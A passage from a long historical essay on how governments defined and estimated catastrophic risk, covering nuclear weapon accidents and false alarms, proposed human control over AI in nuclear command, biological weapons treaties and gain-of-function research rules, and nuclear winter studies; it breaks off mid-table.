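The break-up of the aircraft at Goldsboro defeated several safety mechanisms at once, so their failures were not independent. If four independent mechanisms each failed in one crash out of a hundred, at least three would fail together in only about four crashes in a million. The break-up also showed that Iklé's sensors can't always distinguish a bomb dropped by its crew from one that has fallen out of a wrecked aircraft.

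The Goldsboro bombs predated Walske's letter, but concern about the stockpile's safety continued long after it. In December 1990 three physicists led by Sidney Drell reported to the House Armed Services Committee that serious safety problems, known for at least a decade, remained unresolved. Newer computer models also indicated that experts had underestimated the chance of some existing warheads detonating by accident.

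### When the weapons work and the warning is wrong

A government can also start a nuclear war by mistake when its weapons work perfectly. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced warnings of attacks in which the number of missiles kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. Each time, officers checked the satellites and radars and found no attack.

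The Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system indicated that five American missiles had been launched. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few and told his superiors the alarm was a malfunction. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently set it off. Chatham House, a London policy institute, concluded from a number of such cases that individuals, often disobeying protocol, had "saved the day".

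None of these alarms would have counted against Walske's limits. He could use tests to estimate how often components would fail, but a false alarm leads to war only if leaders believe it and decide to fire, which depends on the political situation at the time. In 2016 RAND found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

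### Sagan and the perfect record

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that organizations are bad at learning from this kind of failure. Commanders want weapons that are both always ready and safe, and the two aims conflict. People who report a near miss may damage their careers or their unit, so they play it down or blame an operator. Adding a safeguard can create new ways to fail by making the system more complicated and encouraging people to rely on it. The American warning system produced a serious false alarm in November 1979 and another, with a different cause, seven months later.

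Stevens's history gives Sagan some support. In 1965 Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's California branch, wrote a paper calling for reform of the laboratory's safety work. Managers recalled it and told him to back his views with specific cases. When he did, his department manager refused to publish the paper, judging the evidence too weak for its conclusions, though a vice president sent it to selected reviewers. But managers did act on some of his criticism. In 1968 the same vice president invited Brumleve to a review of nuclear safety, and that year Sandia set up a nuclear safety department under Stevens.

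The strongest reply to Sagan is the safety record. Rowan points out in *A Perfect Record* (2015) that, despite many accidents, no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident, and nobody has launched a nuclear weapon by accident or without authorization. She credits safety technology and procedures that engineers and officers have refined over decades, but accepts that some risk remains. Anyone who accepts Sagan's theory has to explain why organizations that learn so badly have avoided a disaster for so long.

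The absence of accidental nuclear explosions is good evidence against a high accident rate, but weak evidence about very low rates. The United States has kept an average of perhaps 13,000 warheads for eighty years, or about a million weapon-years. If each weapon had a three-in-a-million chance of exploding by accident each year, the chance of at least one explosion by now would have been 95 per cent, so the true rate is probably lower. But for 10,000 weapons, that rate would mean a 3 per cent chance of an explosion every year, about 75,000 times the yearly risk under Walske's limit for normal conditions. We can't determine from the absence of explosions where the true risk lies between those two levels.

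Close calls give some evidence of how likely an accident is. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* counts thirteen occasions when a weapon came close to detonating by accident or without authorization. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of an explosion, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of no explosions at all. The National Security Archive quotes a writer at one of the weapons laboratories who thought the public should accept that these risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

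### AI near nuclear command

Governments now face the same problem with software that might help detect an attack or advise a commander. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions, occurring over minutes to several years. They thought autonomous weapons unlikely to reach that level soon, given what armies can afford and produce. They considered AI in or around nuclear forces much more dangerous, because a failure there could contribute to a nuclear war. AI systems are prone to unexpected behaviour, and an adversary can deliberately mislead them.

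Governments have responded with rules about who decides, but have set no numerical limit like Walske's. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed, more narrowly, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month Congress declared in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's orders. Late in 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command. The United States and Russia voted against it.

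The American promise of 2022 is the most useful of these because it covers the information a president receives as well as the order to fire. A person is a separate safeguard only if they can check the machine. Petrov could compare the satellite's warning with his own idea of how a war would begin, and ground radar had not confirmed the warning. If one AI system combined the satellite and radar data into a single confident assessment, an officer would still be involved, but one error could mislead both the officer and the machine. The same kind of hidden dependence raised the risk in the stockpile example. Planners could measure it by inserting false AI warnings into exercises and counting how often officers rejected them.

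## 1969 to today: biological weapons and research judged by purpose

Rules for warheads and warning systems assumed that governments would keep their nuclear weapons, but in 1969 the United States decided to have no biological weapons. Its programme had just reached fruition after 25 years, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis. A ban needed a definition that could tell a weapons plant from a vaccine plant, since both may grow the same germs. Diplomats defined the danger by what people meant to do with the germs.

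### The 1969 review

In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that he was increasingly worried about America's chemical and biological warfare programmes. A year earlier thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve gas. In *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, Kissinger (1969) ordered several departments to review the whole subject and report by 5 September.

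The staff of the National Security Council summarised the results in October, describing biological agents as highly toxic, relatively cheap, hard to control and unreliable. A small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could be confident of predicting or confining the effects. Retaliation would be slow, because a government would need time to recognise an attack and prepare its own, then would have to wait for the enemy to fall ill. In an all-out nuclear war, biological weapons would probably add nothing. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Incapacitating agents seemed useful only against a poorly defended country that could not escalate.

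The staff accepted that a secret attack might kill a large part of the American population. They thought the United States would probably be unable to identify the attacker, so its own arsenal would not deter an attack. The only useful responses they could suggest were better warning devices and public health measures. The Pentagon's civilian leaders recommended research for defence only, and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed.

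The review treated chemical weapons differently. Nerve gas acts quickly, and an army that retaliated with it could force the attacker to fight in masks and protective clothing too. The United States kept its stock of about 30,000 tons of chemical agents. The National Security Council's decision memorandum, *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*, ended official use of the term "chemical and biological warfare", though the UN had put both kinds of weapon in a single clause in 1948.

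Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger from the university, also argued that biological weapons would put the United States at a disadvantage, because they were a cheap means of mass destruction that smaller nations could acquire, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside chat with Dr Matthew Meselson*. Nuclear weapons were so expensive that few countries could build them, which benefited the United States. If American scientists perfected a cheaper way to kill as many people, they would be doing other countries' research for them. In an interview for PBS's *Plague War*, Meselson added that biological weapons were cheap only by comparison. The American programme had cost hundreds of millions of dollars and employed thousands of technical staff.

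The staff judged biological weapons useless to a country that already had nuclear weapons. Poor countries might still want them, because a government without nuclear weapons that wanted only to threaten an enemy's cities would care much less about delayed effects and poor control. Meselson's argument therefore holds even if the staff underrated the weapons, as the programme's technical success suggests they may have.

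Nixon renounced lethal biological weapons and "all other methods of biological warfare" on 25 November 1969, in a text printed as *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) in the Public Papers of the Presidents. He confined research to defence and asked the Pentagon how to dispose of its stocks. He warned that such weapons "may produce global epidemics and impair the health of future generations", but did not estimate deaths or probability. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon expected to answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so he was not relying on other countries' goodwill.

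Nixon's 1969 statement renouncing biological weapons did not settle the status of toxins. Because toxins cannot multiply, an official could class them with nerve gas. Meselson (1970), in *What Policy for Toxins?*, urged Kissinger to group them with biological weapons and told him the country would lose nothing important by it. On 14 February 1970 Nixon renounced toxin weapons too, including any made without a living organism. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stocks, with one known exception. In 1975 a Senate committee found that someone at the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a laboratory, against the president's order.

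### A ban with no number in it

Britain had already drafted a treaty against biological weapons, and Nixon supported its aims. The Soviet Union at first insisted that the treaty also cover chemical weapons but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Nearly 190 countries have since joined.

Under the first article of the Biological Weapons Convention, governments may never develop, make, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". "Prophylactic" covers vaccines, and "protective" covers things like masks and detectors. Lawyers call this test of purpose the general purpose criterion. The article doesn't list germs or set a casualty threshold, and it limits quantities only in relation to purpose,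 so a vaccine manufacturer can justify holding more of a dangerous bacterium than a hospital can. The article also bans weapons designed to deliver such agents, such as a bomb filled with that bacterium.

The criterion covers several things that the UN's 1948 definition missed or left in doubt, including crop diseases, agents that only incapacitate, and new organisms. The 1972 convention would automatically apply to a virus first built in 2040, even if nobody could show that its effects would be comparable to an atomic bomb's.

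The Biological Weapons Convention provides for no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, but the accused may hold a veto there. Baruch had tried to remove that obstacle in 1946. The convention also permits defensive research, which outsiders can find hard to distinguish from preparation for an attack. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small production plant from commercial parts, to learn what an enemy might do. Officials said this was defensive, but they might not have accepted that explanation from another government that had done the same in secret.

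### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

The convention entrusted its official copies to the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain. At about the time the Soviet Union signed, its leaders began a large expansion of their biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, nominally a civilian producer of medicines. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, some of whom worked on genetically altered pathogens.

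In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed almost 70 people near a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this the following year but could not demand an inspection. People can catch anthrax by eating diseased animals, and in the 1980s Meselson found the Soviet account plausible. In the early 1990s he and his wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, led a team to the city. The Harvard Crimson's *Chemical Warfare Fears Misplaced Meselson Says* describes how students helped to map the paths that escaped germs might have taken. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the laboratory on a single day. Contaminated meat could not explain this pattern.

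By then Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the programme existed, and senior scientists who defected from Biopreparat had described it. Nobody has seriously argued that it was legal under the convention. The general purpose criterion was enough to judge the programme once the facts were known, but for nearly twenty years governments outside the Soviet Union lacked those facts. A limit on quantity would have been just as useless without inspectors, because Soviet officials could have lied about the amount, as they had about the meat.

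### Purpose or quantity

Once inspectors can enter a plant, a limit on quantity is easier to apply than a rule about purpose, because they can weigh the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough that someone might have made a bomb from it. This works for plutonium because it does not multiply, but germs do, so a laboratory with a tiny sample may be a few weeks from having a large amount, while an honest vaccine plant may hold a large amount for years. In 1948 the military writer Hanson Baldwin warned, in a passage quoted by the publisher ABC-CLIO, that no scheme of control over biological agents could guarantee safety, because peacetime medicine needs them and small installations can produce them.

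Judging purpose avoids that problem but produces false accusations. Suppose a country has 1,000 plants that could grow a dangerous bacterium and one of them makes weapons. If inspectors judge purpose correctly 95 per cent of the time, they will probably catch the weapons plant, but they will also accuse about 50 honest ones. An accused plant would have about a 2 per cent chance of being guilty. Inspectors could make fewer errors by looking longer, but they would also see more commercial secrets. The United States made similar arguments in July 2001, when it rejected a draft inspection agreement after more than six years of negotiation. It said the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

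Quantity can still be evidence of purpose, as UN inspectors showed in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq denied making biological weapons. The inspectors found that in 1988 it had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients used to grow bacteria, though its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraqi officials could not account for the difference, and in July 1995 they admitted to an offensive programme. The inspectors had unusual powers because Iraq had lost a war. A government that expected such a check could also have spread its purchases over many years and buyers.

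The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 judges chemicals by both purpose and quantity. It bans toxic chemicals held in any amount for purposes it does not permit, and requires companies and governments to declare certain chemicals above stated quantities. These thresholds run from 100 grams a year for some nerve agents to 30 tonnes for common industrial chemicals, and inspectors use them to decide where to look. A company just below a threshold can still be violating the ban. Using both tests seems the better design where inspectors exist, though it would do less for living agents, because a small culture can grow quickly.

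### Asilomar

Purpose does little to help a university decide which experiments to allow, since nearly all its researchers have peaceful purposes. Biologists faced this problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that the new organisms might escape and cause disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume.

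The scientists sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level with stricter containment, such as sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do for the time being. Nobody had an accident rate, so they based the categories on informed guesses that they expected to revise. The organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building up Biopreparat.

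The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar plan into guidelines in 1976, with stricter rules for cultures larger than ten litres. NIH relaxed many of the rules within a few years as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. Asilomar succeeded partly because the scientists had set the rules themselves and could loosen them when evidence arrived. This also meant that the people assessing the danger were those who wanted to do the experiments.

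The guidelines applied to a technique, so a laboratory studying a dangerous natural germ could fall outside them while one altering a harmless germ was covered. In August 2026 NIH proposed a replacement in *Request for Comment* (2026). According to an NIH comparison (2026), the new rules would cover natural agents that cause disease in people, genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, and toxins, wherever there is a known or potential risk to human health. They would still apply only to institutions that receive NIH money.

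### The influenza disputes

In 2011 two laboratories, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, reported altered versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. Both laboratories had a peaceful purpose and argued that the work would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and test vaccines early. Opponents feared that there would be an accident or that a reader would repeat the work to cause harm.

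A federal advisory board recommended in December 2011 that the journals leave important details out of the two papers. It reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and the journals published both that year. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused similar work for about a year. The government began reviewing its own projects against a list of 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories reported several accidents, including possible exposures of staff to live anthrax. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals.

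Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, whose research centre later moved to Johns Hopkins, estimated in 2014 that one laboratory working for one year on such viruses had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic, with an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, the chance was about one in 33 billion a year. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from actual infections in high-security laboratories. Fouchier multiplied in the effects of vaccination, special equipment and quarantine. If those safeguards can fail together, his estimate has the same weakness as Walske's one in a billion.

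Because risk estimates differed so widely, officials defined the next rules in words rather than numbers. The 2017 framework that ended the funding pause covered enhanced pathogens that were likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It exempted work to develop vaccines and monitor natural viruses, so purpose again became part of the test. Few projects ever went to the reviewers. After 2020, a dispute over whether NIH should have sent them its grant for coronavirus experiments in Wuhan made the definition a political issue.

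### Johns Hopkins and the limit of control

Also in 2017, Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed defining global catastrophic biological risks as those in which biological agents could cause "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" beyond the combined power of governments and the private sector to control. The agent may come from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack. The definition does not consider purpose, which makes sense for people planning a response, since hospitals face the same patients whatever the source.

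The threshold depends on the world's capacity to respond, so unlike a death count, it could include a virus in a decade without vaccines and exclude the same virus in the next. But officials can disagree about whether an event was out of control, as they might over COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, more than the 10 million mark that Willis and colleagues cite, yet governments kept working and companies produced vaccines within a year. The word "sudden" may also exclude AIDS, which has killed more than 40 million people over four decades.

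### The American rules of 2024 to 2026

The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024, with a longer list of agents and a separate category for pathogens with pandemic potential. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful in specified ways. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of NIH called it the first explicit prohibition of such work.

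| Year | Test for closer control | What fell outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 listed agents and seven kinds of experiment | Unlisted agents, including the SARS virus |
| 2014 | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Every other pathogen |
| 2017 | Enhanced pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably and cause severe disease | Vaccine development and surveillance |
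| 2024 | A longer list, plus any pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | Less dangerous changes to unlisted agents |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, seven outcomes, and possible "significant negative societal consequences" | Purely computational work, in most cases |

The seven outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct agent. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such experiments, points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that most of these outcomes appeared in a 2004 National Academies report. He welcomes the new policy and reads it as barring the kind of work that Fouchier and Kawaoka did. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules.

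*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from judging research by a limited list of pathogens to judging it by its potential consequences. A list is easy to check, though it goes out of date. Under the new test, much ordinary virology could produce one of the seven outcomes. For instance, scientists have long adapted viruses to grow in eggs for vaccines, which alters what the viruses can infect. The decision therefore depends on what "significant negative societal consequences" means. The U.S. Government gives the example of a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. A bad winter of ordinary influenza can do that in some cities, so the threshold is far below the Johns Hopkins one. A low threshold is reasonable for deciding which experiments to fund, because cancelling one costs much less than preparing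 for a global disaster, but it also makes the term easier to apply too broadly.

The policy also gives no numbers for likelihood. It bans work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome but does not define "substantial". Elsewhere it defines research as having the potential for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and it excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. Suppose an experiment has one chance in 10,000 of producing a virus that escapes and kills 10 million people. Experts might well call that highly unlikely, but the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, and few review boards would knowingly approve it.

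The scientist who wants to do an experiment first judges whether it falls under the rules and must confirm that judgement in writing. If it might, the university sends the funding agency a risk assessment, and a single national review body advises on whether the experiment is banned. That body may audit up to a quarter of the cases that scientists declared outside the rules. A scientist who finds during a project that it may meet the definition of dangerous research must stop and report it within 24 hours. An institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years over a violation, which gives universities reason to avoid borderline research.

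Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy already addresses part of this concern by allowing research on vaccines and treatments, and a footnote instructs reviewers to weigh those benefits against the possible harm. Purpose is therefore one consideration under the policy, whereas it decides the case under the 1972 convention. It carries less weight in the policy because a virus that escapes from a vaccine laboratory spreads just as fast as one from a weapons plant.

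The policy's reach is still limited. Officials acknowledge that stopping this research everywhere in the United States would take new legislation (Jones Day, 2026). Institutions that receive federal money must report such experiments even when someone else pays for them, but companies that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow the same procedures.

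## 1975 to today: nuclear winter and the damage that war plans left out

When Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he warned that they might cause global epidemics. Officials had paid less attention to whether a nuclear war could ruin countries that took no part in it. In 1975, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency acknowledged in *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* that most studies had dealt with the immediate consequences for the country under attack. Scientists have since described effects that could kill many more people than the blast and fallout in the official estimates, but they still disagree about how likely those effects are.

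### What the official counts covered

In 1974 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency asked the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, to study the wider effects. *Long-term worldwide effects of multiple nuclear-weapons detonations*, by the Academy's National Research Council, assumed a war of about 10,000 megatons and examined the effects on nations far from the explosions. The Council's scientists worried most about the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that harms living things. A nuclear fireball heats air until nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitric oxide, and one molecule of nitric oxide can destroy many molecules of ozone. The agency reported an estimate of up to 5,000 tons of nitric oxide per megaton, or 50 million tons for the whole war. The Academy thought the northern hemisphere might lose 30 to 70 per cent of its ozone.

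The Academy's scientists also thought that a fairly small change in climate could greatly reduce harvests. They could not say how irreversible damage would happen, so they gave no probability for it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which did research for Congress, agreed in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), except that newer research had made the ozone estimate look too alarming. The Office had already challenged Pentagon testimony that a limited nuclear war would cause surprisingly few casualties, and *Physics Today* reported that the Pentagon then revised its figures. The Office's advisers in 1979 included Donald Brennan, who had coined the acronym MAD, and General Dougherty of Strategic Air Command.

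The Office collected the government's own estimates for a large Soviet attack on military and economic targets, which ranged from 70 million to 160 million American deaths, or 35 to 77 per cent of the population. Most of the spread came from different assumptions about shelter and the height of the explosions. A 1977 Pentagon study estimated 155 to 165 million deaths if every warhead burst at ground level and nobody had civil defence, while the civil defence agency estimated 122 million if half the warheads burst in the air. All the estimates included only deaths in the first 30 days and were based on one Soviet strike and one American reply.

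The Office's analysts sorted the uncertain effects into three groups. They could calculate some deaths only by making assumptions about the wind, the time of day and where people would shelter. Other effects, such as fires and shortages of medical care, would certainly occur, but on an unknown scale. The third group, which included major epidemics, political disintegration and irreversible ecological change, consisted of effects that might never occur, and the analysts could estimate neither their odds nor their size. They judged the effects that nobody could calculate "at least as important" as the ones they had calculated.

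In the Office's account of recovery, survivors would live off stocks while they tried to restore production. Suppose a country has one year's supply of food left and produces 40 per cent of what its people need in the first year, with output rising by 15 percentage points a year. It falls short by 60 per cent in the first year and 45 per cent in the second, so the stock runs out before the end of the second year, although production would have met the country's needs in the fifth. If output starts at 60 per cent, the shortfalls are 40, 25 and 10 per cent, and a quarter of the stock remains when production catches up. The death toll after 30 days could be the same in both cases. The Office could not calculate which was more likely, so it commissioned a short story about life after the war in Charlottesville, Virginia.

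### Why planners left out fire

The Office also noted that military planners counted blast and discounted fire. Fire depends on the weather and on what the buildings contain, so ignoring it was cautious for an officer who had to be sure of destroying a factory. But leaving fire out makes estimates of civilian harm too low.

Government analysts took most of their death rates for each level of blast pressure from Hiroshima and applied them to much larger bombs. The area a bomb damages by blast grows more slowly than its energy, but in clear air the area exposed to a given amount of heat grows in direct proportion to the energy.

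A one-megaton bomb releases about 67 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. It produces the same blast pressure over about 16 times the area, but in clear air it can produce the same heat over about 67 times the area. Haze and hills reduce this difference, but a death rate taken from Hiroshima will still tend to understate deaths from fire around a much larger bomb.

Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford, asked in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) why planners left fire out of their damage estimates for half a century after American bombers had burned Tokyo. She traced the omission to the doctrine of precision bombing that American airmen developed before the Second World War. They thought of a target as a particular building to knock down, so after the war the Air Force hired structural engineers, who measured how buildings fail under pressure. Analysts then gave each type of structure a code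 number for its resistance to blast, which planners used to look up how close a bomb had to land. Fire had no such number, and each year of blast research widened the gap between what planners could predict about blast and about fire. Eden estimated that a 300-kiloton bomb over the Pentagon would set fire to 40 to 65 square miles.

Eden's account explains the neglect of fire damage better than the difficulty of predicting it does alone, since planners routinely assigned numbers to other uncertain things, such as how many people would find shelter. Fire may have been harder to predict than blast because the United States tested its bombs over deserts and coral atolls, where it could measure blast but there were no cities that could burn. But Eden describes how the physicist Harold Brode and others had worked out a way to predict fire damage by the early 1990s, and the military still did not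 adopt it. Some specialists also argue that a very large fire is fairly predictable because it creates its own winds.

Leaving out fire also affected McNamara's standard. His analysts estimated that about 200 delivered one-megaton warheads would kill a fifth of the Soviet population, and that the first 100 would kill 15 per cent. If fire had doubled the deaths from those 100, they alone would have killed 30 per cent. Because the planners calculated deaths from blast, their threshold for catastrophe could count only the effects of blast and fallout. The Office of Technology Assessment met a similar limit when it tried to describe the effects of a small terrorist nuclear bomb in a large city. It gave up because the available knowledge concerned military weapons.

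### From burning cities to failed harvests

None of these studies had considered the effects of smoke. In 1980 scientists proposed that dust from a meteor impact had blocked the sun and wiped out more than half of all species. This led the Academy to ask about dust from nuclear explosions. Meanwhile the Swedish journal *Ambio* commissioned the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about ozone after a nuclear war. He and John Birks realised that burning forests would produce enormous amounts of smoke. Later researchers thought their assumption that a million square kilometres of forest might burn was far too high, but others soon began to study smoke from burning cities.

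Nuclear winter is the global cooling that such smoke might cause. The heat of a nuclear explosion starts fires, and the blast wave starts more by breaking gas lines and electrical wiring, though it may also blow some out. If there is enough fuel, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and sends up a tall column of smoke. The smoke contains soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight. Rain usually washes soot out of the troposphere, the lower atmosphere where weather occurs, within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, where there is no rain, can remain for years. Sunlight also warms sooty air and makes it rise, so some smoke may climb into the stratosphere after the fires are out.

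The ground then receives less light and cools. Land cools much faster than the oceans, which hold much more heat, so the interiors of continents cool the most. Rainfall drops because less water evaporates. Crops can fail even without a hard frost if the growing season becomes too short for grain to ripen.

The first difficulty is estimating how much soot the fires would produce. Suppose one warhead sets fire to 50 square kilometres of city holding 20 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the fuel burns, and 2 per cent of what burns turns into soot. That gives a million tonnes of fuel and 10,000 tonnes of soot, so 500 such fires would make 5 million tonnes. If all four guesses are double the true values, the real total is one-sixteenth as large, about 300,000 tonnes. If all four are half the true values, it is 80 million tonnes. The share of soot that reaches the stratosphere is also a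 guess.

### A threshold of 100 megatons

*Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, December 1983) gave the first rough calculation of the whole chain of effects. Historians often call the paper TTAPS, from the initials of its five authors, who included the astronomer Carl Sagan. The five had studied volcanic eruptions and Martian dust storms. They considered several dozen possible wars, with a standard case of 5,000 megatons, according to Physics Today. They found that in many wars of several thousand megatons, daylight would fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures could drop to between −15 and −25 °C. They also claimed that only about 100 megatons exploded over major cities could bring freezing temperatures in summer.

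In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) argued that the two superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. He put the combined yield of their weapons at about 13,000 megatons, so the small attack on cities would use less than 1 per cent of it. He answered the objection that hundreds of megatons of atmospheric tests had not cooled the Earth by noting that governments had spread the tests over many years and held them where there was little to burn.

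Sagan's proposal used a finding about climate to set a limit on weapons. Nearly all earlier thresholds had measured what one side could do to the other, and McNamara's 400 megatons was the minimum that American forces had to be able to deliver. By Sagan's figures, delivering that much to Soviet cities could ruin American harvests even if the Soviet Union did not fire back. But his limit was only as reliable as the estimate of smoke behind it, and the 100-megaton case assumed that every warhead would hit a city.

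American weapons scientists had privately reached similar results. An internal study at Livermore in 1983 found that a full-scale war could cut light in the northern hemisphere by 90 per cent or more and cool continental land by up to 30 °C, according to a National Security Archive account that Portside (2024) reprinted. The agreement is weaker evidence if both groups relied on similar guesses about smoke.

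### The Pentagon's reply

Congress told the secretary of defense to report on the climate question and its implications for strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defence. Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, accepted that the basic mechanism was roughly right. His criticisms of the 1983 calculation were mostly fair. Turco and colleagues had used a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air. The model therefore left out the sea's warming of coastal land and spread the smoke over the whole hemisphere at once. They had themselves acknowledged the problem with the oceans. A Pentagon-funded study of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities had also found between 30 and nearly 300 times less wildfire smoke, depending on the month.

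Weinberger quoted a panel of Pentagon advisers who thought the evidence was as consistent with no climatic effect as with months of freezing. He concluded that deterrence, arms control and President Reagan's plan for missile defences "remain fundamentally sound". He claimed that the possible effects strengthened the case for more accurate weapons and for defences. He also wrote that studies that assumed attacks on cities could mislead, because American strategy did not target population.

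That last argument is weak because, as Sagan had pointed out, many military and industrial targets lie in or near cities, and an oil refinery burns the same way whatever the attacker's purpose. Weinberger had a stronger argument for refusing to count on nuclear winter to deter the Soviet Union, since it would deter only leaders who believed in it. But American officials also had to decide where to aim their own weapons, and he said they knew too little to act on that question. He gave the example of exploding bombs lower, which might reduce fires but increase fallout.

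Weinberger never said how likely a severe outcome was. If he had put the chance at one in ten, and such an outcome would starve a billion people, the expected toll would have been 100 million deaths, comparable to the number of Americans the Office of Technology Assessment's sources expected to die directly. A planner could still have kept the same strategy, but would have had to defend it with those deaths included. Weinberger expected reliable answers to take a long time. The Pentagon spent about $1.5 million on the research in fiscal year 1985.

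Others in government were more worried. An outside study for the Pentagon raised questions about targeting and civil defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. A spokesman for FEMA, which ran civil defence, said the agency had not looked into the long-range implications. In 1988 an interagency study projected "severe disruption" of food production, processing and distribution, according to the National Security Archive.

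### Milder results and famine

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research published results from a three-dimensional model that included oceans, seasons and rain that washed out some of the smoke. The average summer cooling in the northern middle latitudes was about 12 °C, roughly a third of the 1983 figure, and it faded within weeks. They judged the chance of a global apocalypse "vanishingly low", and people began to speak of a nuclear autumn. They still took the danger to food seriously, because a few cold weeks in July can destroy a harvest. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and colleagues described their original numbers as first-order estimates.

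RAND's 1980s paper *Nuclear winter* correctly predicted that more research would both confirm and contradict the first findings without necessarily settling the matter. Starting in 2006, Toon, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and others used newer models that followed smoke higher into the atmosphere, and found that it could stay there for years. They also studied smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan.

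In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers, with Robock, Toon and others, published estimates in *Nature Food* of how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They ran a climate model with several quantities of soot, used the results in models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people the remaining food could support two years later.

| War | Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
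|---|---|---|---|
| 100 warheads of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
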